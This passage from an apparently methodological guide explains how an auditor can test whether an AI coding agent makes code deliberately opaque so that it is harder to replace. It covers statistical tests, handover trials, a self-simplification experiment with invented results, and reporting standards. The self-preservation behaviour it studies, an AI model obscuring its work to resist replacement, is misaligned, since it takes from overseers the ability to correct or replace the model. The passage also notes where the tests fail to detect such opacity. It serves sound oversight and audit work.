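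| Strategy | The agent obscures the task script to make itself harder to replace | The excess grows after the agent learns of such a plan |

A missed confound, managers' decisions and general coding habits all produce undirected opacity. Opacity that arises as a side effect of training would still count as directed. A claim that the opacity is strategic needs the strongest evidence, because it is a claim about why the agent acted as it did.

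Several explanations can be true at once, and most of the evidence in the table is ambiguous. For example, if opacity rises after an agent learns that it may be replaced, the agent may be protecting its position, or the organisation may have stopped paying for clean-up or given the agent a rush of last-minute work because it plans to replace it. The auditor would have to check whether opacity also rose at other components that were treated the same way.

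### When the test finds nothing

A result that is not significant does not rule out directed opacity. If 25 of the 60 role components are opaque instead of 32, the excess is 0.75, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +6. Directed opacity also raises the baseline, by about a third of its own size, so an excess of 6, the top of the interval, could mean that the agent has made about nine role components opaque. An organisation that would worry about nine should not be reassured by this result.

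A larger sample narrows the interval, but the test would miss some kinds of directed opacity at any sample size. An agent might write everything it touches equally badly, or keep the important explanations in its private notes, which a code metric would not cover. Adjusting for workload would also hide the effect if the workload grew because the code was opaque.

A negative result can leave the probability of directed opacity only slightly lower. In the base-rate calculation, a negative result from a test with 60% power and a 5% false-positive rate lowers that probability from 1% to 0.4%, or from 10% to about 4.5%. The auditor should report the smallest excess that the test could reliably have detected, instead of concluding that there is no excess.

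### Follow-up evidence

A handover trial directly checks whether the opacity makes the agent hard to replace. The organisation switches the agent off in a test copy of the system and asks a programmer, another vendor's agent or both to run the system for two weeks, handling a realistic list of changes and failures. For both role components and others with similar confounds, the auditor records how long each task takes, how many mistakes the successor makes and what information is missing.

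The auditor should choose the components for the trial at random within each group. If the trial included only the role components with the highest scores, some would have scored high because a programmer happened to work slowly that day, and they would look easier the second time regardless of what the agent had done.

Another option is to ask the agent to simplify its own work. The auditor picks role components and others that start with the same average opacity, asks the agent to make them easy for someone else to maintain, and repeats the timed tasks with new programmers. An independent programmer simplifies separate copies of the originals. These are invented results:

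| | Role components | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 70 |
| After the agent simplifies them | 66 | 50 |
| After the programmer simplifies them | 52 | 50 |

The programmer's result shows that the role components could be made almost as clear as the others. The agent removed about as much opacity as the programmer did in the other components, but very little around its own role. This would be much stronger evidence than the original excess, because the agent and the programmer start from the same code, with the same history and confounds. The agent might still have been more careful with components whose failure would do serious damage, so the auditor should tell it that it is working in a test copy and give it the checks that its changes must pass.

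If the agent simplifies both kinds of component equally well, the organisation has clearer code, but the cause of the original excess opacity remains uncertain, because an agent that obscured its work could still write clearly when asked.

### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the test and see where the result is weak. The report needs to include:

- the definitions of a component, opacity and role, the date when the auditor fixed each one, and any later changes
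- the source and date of each confound, and the reason for treating it as a confounder and not a mediator
- the number of role components that had no suitable comparison
- the observed count, the expected count, the excess with its interval, the p-value and the rules for shuffling
- the simulated false-positive rate and power, with the number of runs and the standard errors
- each negative control, the bias it should reveal, and what the auditor had decided to count as no excess
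- the Γ at which the result stops being significant, next to the effect of a measured confound
- every agent, metric and group that the auditor tested, including those with no significant result
- the explanations that remain possible and the follow-up evidence for or against each one.

The auditor should state the main finding no more strongly than these details allow. In the running example, the auditor could write that exposure alone does not explain the opacity of the role components, that criticality explains nearly half of the excess if it is a confounder, and that the rest could be due to chance.

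Organisations should also publish audits that find nothing, because anyone who wants to estimate the base rate needs them. If a is the false-positive rate, b the power and s the share of all audits that are positive, then

base rate = (s − a) / (b − a)

With a = 5%, b = 60% and s = 8%, the estimate is 3/55, or about 5%. With only 100 audits, its standard error would also be about 5 percentage points, so a useful estimate would require many more audits.
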